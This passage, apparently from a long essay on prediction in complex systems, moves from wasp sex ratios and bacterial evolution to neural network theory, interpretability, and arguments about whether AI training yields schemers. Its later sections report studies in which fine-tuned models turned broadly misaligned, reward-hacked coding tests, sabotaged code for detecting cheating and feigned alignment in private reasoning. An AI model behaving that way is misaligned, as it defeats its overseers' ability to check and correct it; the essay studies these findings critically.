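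Dolbeault raises two difficulties with Darwin's test. A part can have many effects, so it is hard to show that it gives its owner no advantage, and other theories of adaptation would also predict that parts benefit their owners. The philosopher Ronald Brady made a related complaint in *Natural Selection and the Criteria by Which a Theory Is Judged* (1979), which Dolbeault quotes. Biologists predict from single traits, but when a prediction fails they can blame some other, unmeasured factor, because nobody can list all the factors that affect an organism's success. In Scheall's terms, this is the data problem at its worst, because missing data can be used to excuse any result. The complaint is strong against claims about organisms in general but much weaker where the theorist can list and count the factors.

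### Hamilton's sex ratios

In a few species of small wasp, the sex ratio depends mostly on the number of mothers laying eggs in the same place, which can be counted. The English biologist W. D. Hamilton published the theory in 1967 in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*. He considered species in which several mothers lay eggs in one place, their offspring mate there, and only the mated daughters leave to find new places. Brothers then compete with each other for mates. A mother who produces many sons wastes some of them, because one son could have fathered many of the offspring his brothers fathered.

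Suppose that two mothers each lay 20 eggs, 10 sons and 10 daughters. Each mother then has a share in 20 matings, 10 through her daughters and 10 through her sons. If one of them switches to 5 sons and 15 daughters, there are 25 daughters in all, and her sons are a third of the males. She now has a share in 15 matings through daughters and about 8.3 through sons, or 23.3 in total, so her variant will spread. Once both mothers lay 5 sons, each has a share in 30 matings, and a mother who changes to 4 or 6 sons gets slightly less than 30.

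The general result comes from the same count. Let s be the share of sons that one mother lays, and let r be the share that the other n − 1 mothers lay. If all mothers lay the same number of eggs, her success is proportional to

(1 − s) + s × [(1 − s) + (n − 1)(1 − r)] / [s + (n − 1)r].

The first term counts her daughters, and the second gives her sons' share of all the daughters. A ratio that no variant can beat must do best when everyone else uses it. Taking the derivative with respect to s, setting it to zero and putting s equal to r gives 1 − 2s − 1/n = 0, so s = (n − 1)/2n. The share of sons is 0.25 for two mothers and 0.45 for ten, and it approaches one half as the number of mothers grows. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize her daughters.

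The theory now gives a specific prediction because anyone can count the mothers. It also avoids the circularity that worried Popper, because the calculation gives the ratio that will do best before anyone observes which ratio is common. Wasps are a good test because a mother controls the sex of her young. She stores sperm, and she fertilizes an egg to produce a daughter or leaves it unfertilized to produce a son.

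*Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae, comes close to meeting Hamilton's conditions, since its males cannot fly and usually mate where they hatch. Females that lay alone produce roughly one son for every ten eggs, and the share rises toward one half as more females lay together. In 1980 the biologist John Werren reported a more demanding test, in which a second female laid eggs on a pupa that another had already used. If the first mother left 2 sons and 18 daughters and the second adds only 2 eggs, she does best by making both of them sons, who would get about 9 of the 18 matings. One son and one daughter would give her only about 7.3, counting the son's matings and the daughter herself. Hamilton's formula never gives more than half sons because it assumes equal broods, but the same reasoning predicts mostly sons when the second brood is much smaller. As predicted,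 Werren found that second females that laid relatively few eggs produced mostly sons, and that the share of sons fell as their broods grew relative to the first.

The measured ratios do not always match the predicted ones exactly. Part of the gap arose because the original formula assumed that sons have fathers, but these wasps' sons develop from unfertilized eggs and have none. Correcting for this lowers the predicted proportion of sons for two mothers from 0.25 to about 0.21. Later experiments also found that genetic strains of *Nasonia* differ in how they adjust their ratios, which a formula that gives the same best ratio to every mother in the same situation does not explain. The predicted rise in the proportion of sons with the number of mothers has held up better than the exact values. Hamilton's theory still rules out much more than the general mechanism does. A species whose sons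 cannot leave the place where they hatch, but whose mothers lay half sons even when alone, would contradict it, and an observer could check whether the sons mate only there.

### Lenski's twelve populations

Richard Lenski began a much longer test in February 1988. He started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain and kept them in identical flasks with a small amount of glucose. Every day his group moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. They measure fitness by growing an evolved population and its revived ancestor in the same flask and comparing how many times each doubles.

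Fitness rose in all twelve populations, which after 20,000 generations were on average about 70% fitter than their ancestor. If fitness had been equally likely to rise or fall in each flask, the chance of a rise in all twelve would have been 1 in 4,096. The result is also not true by definition. Each new variant only had to beat the variants around it, and a series of such winners could have ended with one that lost to the ancestor, as in rock, paper, scissors.

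Whether fitness rises or falls also depends on conditions that the experimenters control. If they repeatedly restart a population from one randomly chosen cell, selection has almost no variation to act on, and harmful mutations build up by chance. Travis Kibota and Michael Lynch did this with *E. coli* in the 1990s, and fitness fell on average. The theory predicts that fitness will rise in large populations and fall under this treatment, and experimenters have observed both.

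Neither prediction specifies which abilities will evolve. Lenski's flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 30,000 generations, one of the twelve populations became the first to evolve the ability to use it. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that they had rerun evolution from frozen samples of that population. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations had apparently made it easier to evolve. Nobody could have predicted in 1988 that any population would gain this ability, or which one.

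How rarely the ability evolved also depended on the conditions. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues reported that when they grew *E. coli* for long periods with citrate as almost the only food, the ability to use it evolved dozens of times, sometimes within about a dozen generations. A biologist who had seen only Lenski's flasks might have concluded that this almost never happens.

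## Whether neural networks are complex in Hayek's sense

Lenski's group could restart evolution from frozen bacteria, but nobody could record every mutation in every cell. With a neural network, engineers can save every weight at every step of training, and they can get the same network again by repeating the same steps from the same starting point with the same hardware and software. Hayek blamed the limits of prediction mainly on missing facts, but he also thought that prediction is hard wherever the outcome depends on how the parts are connected. His account may therefore apply even to a system that people can inspect completely. Whether it applies to neural networks depends on what one wants to predict about them.

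### Weaver's billiard table

Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, explained the difference with a billiard table. Nineteenth-century mechanics can predict the path of one ball and, with much more effort, the paths of two or three. With ten or fifteen balls, the same theory applies, but the calculation takes an unmanageable amount of labor. With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem becomes easy again if one asks about averages. Nobody can follow any one ball, but a physicist can calculate how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second and how far a ball usually travels between collisions.

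Weaver called this disorganized complexity. A life insurance company relies on it when it predicts how many customers will die next year without knowing when any one of them will die. The method fails if the billiard balls are not moving haphazardly. Weaver imagined lining them up parallel to one rail and starting them all in the same direction at right angles to it. They would never hit each other, and the averages would be wrong.

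Many of the problems that interested Weaver fell between the motion of one billiard ball and the average behavior of millions, such as why an evening primrose opens when it does and what the price of wheat depends on. He called these problems of organized complexity because they involve a sizable number of factors that form a connected whole, and he thought the organization mattered more than the number. He expected science to learn to handle them within fifty years, with the help of electronic computers and teams drawn from several disciplines. Hayek borrowed Weaver's distinction between organized and disorganized complexity but did not share his optimism.

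### Computers found in nature

In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, Hayek illustrated why statistics fails where connections matter by imagining that people had found computers in nature, in large numbers, and wanted to predict their behavior. He argued that no amount of statistics on how inputs and outputs correlate would help. People would need to know the theory of the computers' structure, meaning the mathematics built into them.

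Hayek thought statistics could help with complex structures only when there are many of the same kind and the unit counted is the whole structure, as when a biologist counts how often two traits occur together in members of a species. The observer then needs an independent way to tell which structures belong to that kind.

Hayek's claim about computers is too strong. If a machine adds two numbers from 0 to 99, a table of 10,000 entries predicts its every output. With ten-digit numbers the table would need about 10²⁰ entries, so the observer has to find the rule for addition. Statistics may still help, since a pattern in the sums can suggest the rule. But Hayek is right that a record of past inputs and outputs doesn't by itself show what the machine will do with an input unlike any in the record.

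A trained neural network resembles one of these found computers, because nobody designs the method by which it gets its answers.

### What averages predict about training

Training normally starts from random weights, which is close to the haphazard motion Weaver required. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that it is all but hopeless to follow the individual weights of a large network. But they review a growing body of theory that treats each layer of a network as if it had infinitely many neurons, the simple units that make up a layer. Physicists do much the same when they derive the law for a liter of gas by imagining infinitely many molecules.

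Suppose, for example, that a network's output is the sum of a million neurons' contributions, divided by 1,000. If each contribution starts at +1 or −1 at random, the sum is typically about 1,000 in size, so the output is about 1. Training can raise the output by 1 by adding 0.001 to each contribution. In this kind of training, which researchers call "lazy", the neurons hardly change, and a theorist can work out the course of training from the network's state at the start.

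If the network divides the sum by a million instead, its output starts near zero, and training has to shift the contributions by about 1 on average to raise the output by 1. In this "rich" training, the neurons change a great deal, and groups of them come to respond to different features of the data. Theorists can still describe the network by the distribution of its neurons, without following any single one, but they can no longer treat it as fixed. Simon and colleagues consider rich training more realistic because practical networks learn features.

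Engineers can describe some regularities in neural networks without a theory of the neurons. Within one family of networks, the loss on new data (the score for how bad the outputs are) falls smoothly, following a power law, as engineers increase the network's size, the amount of data or the amount of computation. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in data would cut the loss by about 21%. Simon and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent in advance from the data and the design of the network. Engineers instead measure it on small runs and extrapolate, which lets them predict a larger network's loss but not which abilities it will have.

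Another regularity yields a numerical prediction. Suppose the loss is ½aw², where w is a single weight and a measures how sharply the loss curves. A step of gradient descent with step size η changes w to (1 − ηa)w. If a is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step moves w to the other side of the minimum and farther from it. With a step size of 0.01, this happens when a exceeds 200.

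In real networks, which have many weights, researchers track the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. When they compute each step from all the training examples, this curvature typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. It stops rising because the loss of a real network is not exactly quadratic, and steps that overshoot push the weights toward flatter regions. If typical networks settled at half or twice that value, the theory would be wrong. The theory therefore rules out far more than Hayek expected of a theory about a system with millions of variables.

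Networks that start with very different weights can also have nearly the same averages after training. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports a measure computed over pairs of images of the same class, for networks that recognize handwritten digits. In one type of network, the measure ranged from 13% to 99.96% before training. After training with five different sets of random choices, it was always between 88.82% and 89.02%. This evidence comes from only five runs on an easy task.

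For quantities like these, networks behave much like Weaver's crowded billiard table. But none of the regularities lets us predict which images a network will get wrong, or how it will handle a kind of input missing from its training.

### Equal scores, different networks

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested whether networks with nearly equal losses also behave alike on new kinds of input. They trained 278 small networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They represented each city by a string of characters and never gave the networks its coordinates. The runs differed only in their random seeds, which determined the starting weights and the order of the examples. All 278 finished with losses within 5% of each other.

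Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network, training it further to give the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In the training examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new examples of this kind, the median network got 89% right. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30%. The loss hardly helped to pick out these 15, since two of them were among the 27 networks with the lowest loss, about as many as would be expected in a random draw of 27.

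In the next experiment, the researchers trained two of the poor networks to imitate a good one. Copying its outputs brought their predictions closer to its own, but after fine-tuning they still scored about 7% on the mixed examples. Copying its activations, the numbers that a layer computes on the way to an output, raised their scores to 28% and 27%. This is about as close as an experiment has come to Hayek's computers found in nature, because the networks' ordinary outputs were already much alike and the difference that mattered was in their internal structure.

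The effect also appeared in Pythia, a family of small public language models with ten versions trained from different seeds. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, cities and countries, the models had to combine two facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% among the versions with 160 million weights, and from 30% to 54% among those with 410 million. Yang and Park caution that most of their evidence comes from the artificial world of cities, and that nobody knows whether the effect persists in much larger models.

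Hayek's exception for whole structures applies here. An observer can tell from the shared training recipe which networks belong to the kind, and the 278 runs are a sample of it. From 15 good networks in 278, a statistician can estimate that the recipe produces a good one in roughly 3% to 9% of runs. This is a prediction about the next hundred runs, of the same sort as the insurer's. It is less useful to a company that trains one very large model, because the company cannot afford hundreds of runs to learn the odds.

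Counting runs can also mislead when the test set changes. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that small changes to an input won't change a network's answer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the seeds that did best on one test set also did best on a second, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. For networks trained on the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%.

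Knowing a network's structure can let us make a prediction that holds for every seed. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares an ordinary network with one whose design forces it to handle a rotated scene the same way as the original. Each guided a program that pushes a T-shaped block into position. In five independent pairs, the ordinary network's error grew by 4.5 to 15.2 degrees when the block had to reach orientations missing from training, while the other network's error grew by at most 0.3 degrees.

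The theory makes a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense. It predicts which design will cope with new orientations, but not how badly the other will fail, which varied more than threefold. The specially designed network did better in all five pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times if the two designs were equally good.

### The dispute over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained network's behavior by finding the parts that produce it. They use the term "circuit" for a group of connected parts that carries out a recognizable step of a computation. Circuits matter to Hayek's question because their function depends on how the parts connect, so no average over the weights would reveal them.

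In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small neural network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. They showed that it turned the numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometry. Later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to the design or starting weights could produce networks that solved the same problem by a different method.

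Larger models also contain recognizable circuits. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas between the input "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

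Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that this project is misguided. They said large networks are complex systems with too many weights for anyone to compress into an explanation a person could understand. They recommended studying how a network represents ideas at a higher level instead of studying its individual parts. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had set a goal a few weeks earlier of developing methods that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

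Evidence from 2025 supports parts of both positions. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to a popular tool for splitting activations into understandable features, because a much simpler classifier had done better at recognizing harmful requests. In December, the team said it would aim for partial understanding that helps with particular tasks. In November, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training networks in which most weights had to be zero. They found circuits about sixteen times smaller than in ordinary networks with a similar loss. Such networks take far more compute to train than ordinary ones of the same ability, so the result does not make the largest models any easier to understand.

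Simon and colleagues expect interpretability to succeed as something like the biology of neural networks, with a mathematical theory of training playing the role of physics. They concede that interpretability is still mostly qualitative and relies heavily on human judgment. They also note that it rests on assumptions nobody has fully tested, such as that a circuit occupies a limited part of the network and that features correspond to directions in activation space.

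The argument from complexity fails if it means that nobody can find mechanisms in a complex system. Organisms are complex, and biologists have still worked out how cells copy DNA. Hayek's position allows for this, since he expected explanations of the principle even where a full account of one instance was impossible. The argument is stronger against the use that matters most for safety, which is showing that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive. That requires an explanation that leaves nothing important out, and success on a quarter of the prompts falls far short. Finding one deceptive circuit, however, would be enough to show that the tendency exists.

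### Which facts are missing

Simon and colleagues write that nothing about the learning process is hidden, and that complexity, not opacity, makes a theory difficult. Hayek's data problem, the shortage of particular facts, therefore does not arise inside the network, at least for people who have its weights. Outsiders often lack the weights because companies keep those of many leading models private.

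In his Nobel lecture, Hayek claimed that deriving a prediction would be easy once someone had all the data. Neural networks offer a test of this claim, and in one sense he was right. Anyone who has the weights and a prompt can run a copy and learn exactly what the original would answer, as long as both make the same random choices. But the copy does not explain the answer, and it covers only the prompts that somebody tries. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words, so running the copy can reveal cases of dangerous advice but cannot show that the model never gives it.

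Nothing guarantees a shortcut. Caton (2025), in *Hayek and the Machines*, connects Hayek's thinking about complex systems with Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish, and infers that the details of what a program does stay obscure until someone runs it. The proof doesn't quite support that conclusion, since some programs clearly will finish, and a network that computes one answer always does. It does rule out a general method that would work for all programs. Researchers may find a shortcut for a given network, such as the threshold of 2/η, but they have to do so case by case.

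Neural networks have an unusual form of the theory problem, in which a theory leaves out variables or connections that matter. The complete equations leave nothing out, but they are as large as the network, so a theory that a person can use has to ignore most of the weights. Nobody knows in general which ones are safe to ignore. Yang and Park had every number in their 278 networks and still could not find a formula that reliably picked out the good ones before fine-tuning. Their best method put 7 of the 15 good networks in its top tenth, which is much better than chance but fewer than half.

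The facts that remain unavailable are mostly outside the network. Yang and Park knew that their test would combine cities from two groups because they designed it that way. The developer of a chatbot does not know what its users will ask, what documents they will paste in, or how they will respond to its answers. Those facts are scattered among millions of people, like the knowledge that sets prices in Hayek's markets, and many of them do not exist until the conversation takes place. Developers can test a model on a sample of past conversations, but the sample cannot include situations that have not yet occurred. Further training adds to the uncertainty, since even narrow training can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects.

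## Arguments from selection about what AI training produces

Nobody can work out from a network's weights how it will behave in every new situation, so some alignment researchers apply selection arguments to the training process. These arguments infer what kind of thing a process will produce from what it rewards. Hamilton's theory of sex ratios was also a selection argument. It succeeded because he could calculate which ratio would do best for a given number of mothers laying eggs in one place, and observers could count the mothers. Alignment researchers can neither calculate which kind of network training will favor nor measure the conditions that determine it.

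### Ice cream and red barns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, made evolution their main analogy in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favored whatever drives led our ancestors to leave offspring at the time, such as a taste for sugar, rather than giving them a simple wish for as many offspring as possible. People later used technology to satisfy that taste without the nutrition. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the example of sucralose, a sweetener with no food value.

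Gradient descent also rewards only outward behavior. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colors or its owner's approving looks. Each drive would get the barn painted, so all of them would earn the same training score. They would lead to different behavior once the AI was smarter and could change its surroundings. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in the book that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

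That conclusion combines two claims. The first, as the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, is that one can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want in other settings. The second is that its preferences will almost certainly be bad. The first is a statement of ignorance and rules out no outcomes, while the second rules out a great many. The second follows from the first only with the further premise that bad outcomes make up nearly all the possibilities, weighted by how likely training is to produce them.

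The analogy does support a more modest pattern prediction. Yudkowsky has suggested that aliens who studied early humans might have expected them to love bear fat with honey and salt, and would not have thought of ice cream. In the LessWrong post *i ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes to prove a point*, six tasters rated that dish and ice cream out of ten, and both averaged 8.5. One commenter argued that aliens could have predicted plant sugar and cream, which farmers can produce in bulk, though ice cream in particular would be harder. Others replied that this is much easier to say in hindsight. Still, the kind of food seems more predictable than the dish. By analogy, an AI should come to want things that went along with high scores in training, and should not develop strong drives toward things that had no connection with the score.

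The claim that training won't produce exactly what the developers intended rules out far less than a claim about which errors an assistant will make. Suppose testers watch an assistant in 20 situations and record each time whether it does what its developers wanted. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible records, and the first claim excludes only the one with no errors. A claim that the assistant will mostly err by flattering its users would be false if most of its errors were of another kind, which testers could easily find.

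### The genome and the weights

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, call the book's case unfalsifiable and argue that the analogy compares the wrong things. They point out that natural selection can change an animal only through its genome, which contains nothing of what the animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behavior. They consider gradient descent closer to human learning, where upbringing predicts values quite well. For example, a child raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

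Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* they put the human genome, which has to specify a whole brain, at about 750 megabytes. They argue that the genome had no room for a complete guide to lying, so genes that build real friendship were a compact way to make people who looked like good friends. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of separate patterns, so it has less need of such shortcuts.

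Access to every weight gives less control than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and the correct output is 2. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount until their sum is 2, so a network that starts with weights (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and one that starts at (3, −3) ends at (4, −2). Both fit the training examples perfectly, but if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 4. Yang and Park found the same problem on a larger scale in 278 networks, whose losses were nearly equal but whose results on mixed questions varied widely.

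Barnett and colleagues could still reply, with good reason, that developers can add the missing kind of example and train again. No one could do this during natural selection. The LessWrong post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* discusses this difference. Breeders choose the trait they want and can correct course, although they also get traits they did not choose. Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959, and some of the descendants had floppy ears and spotted coats. Critics have since noted that some of these traits already existed in his original fur-farm stock.

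### Counting goals

The missing premise, that most possible goals are bad, is the core of an argument that Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines in *Scheming AIs*. He defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. According to his strict counting argument, a non-scheming AI needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-run goal, because good behavior in training serves nearly all of them. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so other things equal we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a less precise version, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight. He estimates a 25% probability of scheming if developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

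*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) parodies this reasoning by arguing that it would also prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Its example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems with 19,999 possible answers each, so about 10^430,000,000 tables of answers agree with all the examples. Only one of these tables is correct everywhere, and nearly all the others are wrong on almost every problem outside the examples, yet the network gets new sums right. Training can also reach bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that classified nearly all their training data correctly but did no better than chance on new data, and the weights of these networks were often close to those of good ones.

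The mistake, in their view, is to treat every possibility as equally likely. The result then depends on how one divides the possibilities, and dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a probability of one half. The possibilities aren't equally likely in the two-weight network either. Infinitely many pairs of weights add up to 2, but training that starts near (0, 0) always ends near (1, 1).

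In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this reasoning with the creationist claim that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. Evolution modifies existing proteins rather than drawing new ones at random. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so it takes few changes to get from one to the other. AI developers likewise start from human writing and earlier AI systems. Gyges concludes that the number of possible dangerous minds is little evidence of the chance of building one, but does not conclude that AI is safe.

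Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected argument in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. Simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so a count of settings can favor the network that really adds. A skeptical commenter asked what the counting contributes once simple functions already get more weight. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The same commenter cited an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI trained on a video game where the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end. It learned to go right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games fixed this, although countless strange strategies would also have fit the new games.

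A defender of the argument replied that this remedy would not work on a schemer, because an AI that knows it is in training will do the right thing in every example, whatever it wants. The defender conceded that counting gives negligible evidence if such AIs are unrealistic for other reasons. Belrose and Pope's parody is unpersuasive here because success on new sums shows that training favors functions that generalize, but a schemer would also get new sums right. Their own estimate for scheming, perhaps 0.1%, depends on contested claims about which functions training prefers, and they derive it no more strictly than Carlsmith derives his 25%.

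A schemer behaves well in training by definition, so good behavior there cannot count against the claim. Contrary evidence would have to come from the AI's internal workings, or from situations where it believed it could safely seize power and did not. According to *counting arguments in ai safety*, a LessWrong post from 2026, such arguments usually hold only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. Unless whoever makes the argument says beforehand what would count as such a reason, someone can always find one after an AI turns out well and use it to excuse the failed prediction.

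### Competition among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks applied selection to the whole population of AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, since developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and copy what succeeds. He predicted that companies and armies under pressure to win will adopt systems that do more without human supervision, deceive when it is advantageous, and acquire influence. Hendrycks called such traits selfish in the biological sense, meaning that they help a system spread at others' expense, whatever the system intends.

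The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that this process looks more like domestication. People choose which systems to copy, and they may prefer docile ones, as they did with dogs. Market competition alone would not change that if customers want obedience. They did agree with Hendrycks that AIs that copied themselves without human control could become very dangerous.

The dispute is mostly about whether buyers favor or avoid systems with traits such as deception, which depends on what they can see and care about. Suppose 1% of deployed systems have some deceptive trait, and in each round of replacement buyers adopt systems with it 10% more often than others. The trait will reach half of all systems after about 48 rounds. If buyers adopt them 10% less often, the trait will shrink toward zero. Hendrycks's mechanism is the same in both cases. Selection worked in both directions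 in April 2025. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and later said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from them. It withdrew the version within days, after complaints.

A selection argument that rules out some outcomes would specify the trait and the market. For example, deception that buyers cannot detect should spread faster where developers compete harder. Researchers could check this by testing successive AI systems in several markets, though it would be hard to find markets that differ only in competition.

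### Narrow training, broad misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior beyond that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without disclosing them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising Nazi leaders or saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6%. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A control model, trained on examples in which the user requested the same insecure code for a computer security class, gave almost no misaligned answers.

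Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect advice in any field led to broadly misaligned answers on 44 unrelated test prompts, while correct advice did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples, had a similar effect. The reward was only a single number, so the researchers suspect that this training draws on a representation the model already has.

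To find the representation behind the misalignment, researchers split GPT-4o's activations into about 2.1 million features and looked for those whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. A feature for a "toxic persona" was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

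Emergent misalignment varies from one question to the next. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal responses to the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. The paper also varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that fitted the training data as well and stayed better aligned overall.

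### Training that rewards cheating

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well by means its designers did not intend. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning (training with rewards) on real Anthropic coding tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on other measures, although the training did not reward those other behaviors. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. Its private reasoning showed it pretending to share its developers' aims in about half of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where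 it acted on its own.

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is a replication with a public model, Llama-3.3-70B, and 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong. The model could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. Jose and Stastny scored misalignment with an automated auditor and two scenarios, one where the model could blackmail someone and one where it could frame a colleague. Scores rose when cheating began, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. With inoculation prompts, models that cheated scored about the same as models that did not.

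Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced some of the harmful generalization in 2026 but found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts. The extent of harmful generalization and the effectiveness of inoculation prompts both seem to depend on the model and the training setup.

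### Which arguments predicted the results

Experts surveyed before Betley's paper appeared found its result highly unexpected, according to Edward Turner and colleagues, who reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller models. The evolution analogy is compatible with the result, but it would have been equally compatible with a model that wrote bad code and changed in no other way. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the finding "a positive update, albeit a minor one", because if bad traits come together, training a few good traits may bring others. They would have had no reason to update if their theory had implied the result. They doubt that the finding matters for superintelligence, since a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it.

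The counting argument fits the evidence less well. If training picked almost freely among the many ways to be misaligned, models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on bad car advice should behave oddly in different ways. But Wang and colleagues found the same few features involved in all of these models. Hendrycks's argument is about which systems people copy, so it doesn't apply to a single training run.

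The results are also hard to reconcile with the claim of Barnett and colleagues that developers get what they train for, since nobody rewarded the models for praising Nazis. They fit better with the group's other claim, that the misbehavior Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a sign of alien drives, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, is recognizably human. Models sometimes described themselves in their reasoning as a "bad boy," which fits that description well. But Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025, after the main findings on emergent misalignment, so their claim was not a forecast either.

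Betley's control yielded a directional prediction. If the model generalizes from what its conduct implies about its character, training it on the same conduct should do less harm when the context makes that conduct innocent. Inoculation prompting tests this for cheating, and the prediction held at Anthropic and with Llama, but not at the UK institute.

Jose and Stastny then ran a harder test, in which they fine-tuned Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents before the reward training. The documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate. After it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the other five. Chance alone would give those four runs the four highest scores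 less than 1% of the time, since there are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine.

The researchers suggest that the documents could not override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had absorbed from its original training data. If so, documents should work when they add a link the model doesn't already have. To test this, the researchers wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. The model that had seen these documents judged actions by their consequences far more often after learning to cheat, while learning to cheat without the documents had no such effect. The result supports their explanation, but it comes from one model and one set of tasks, and they concede that it does not show which difference between the two cases matters.

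## The claim that strong optimizers exploit proxies

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an AI they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The AI learned to steer in circles picking up bonus items, and scored well without finishing the race. Alignment researchers see this as an instance of a general pattern in which strong optimizers exploit proxies.

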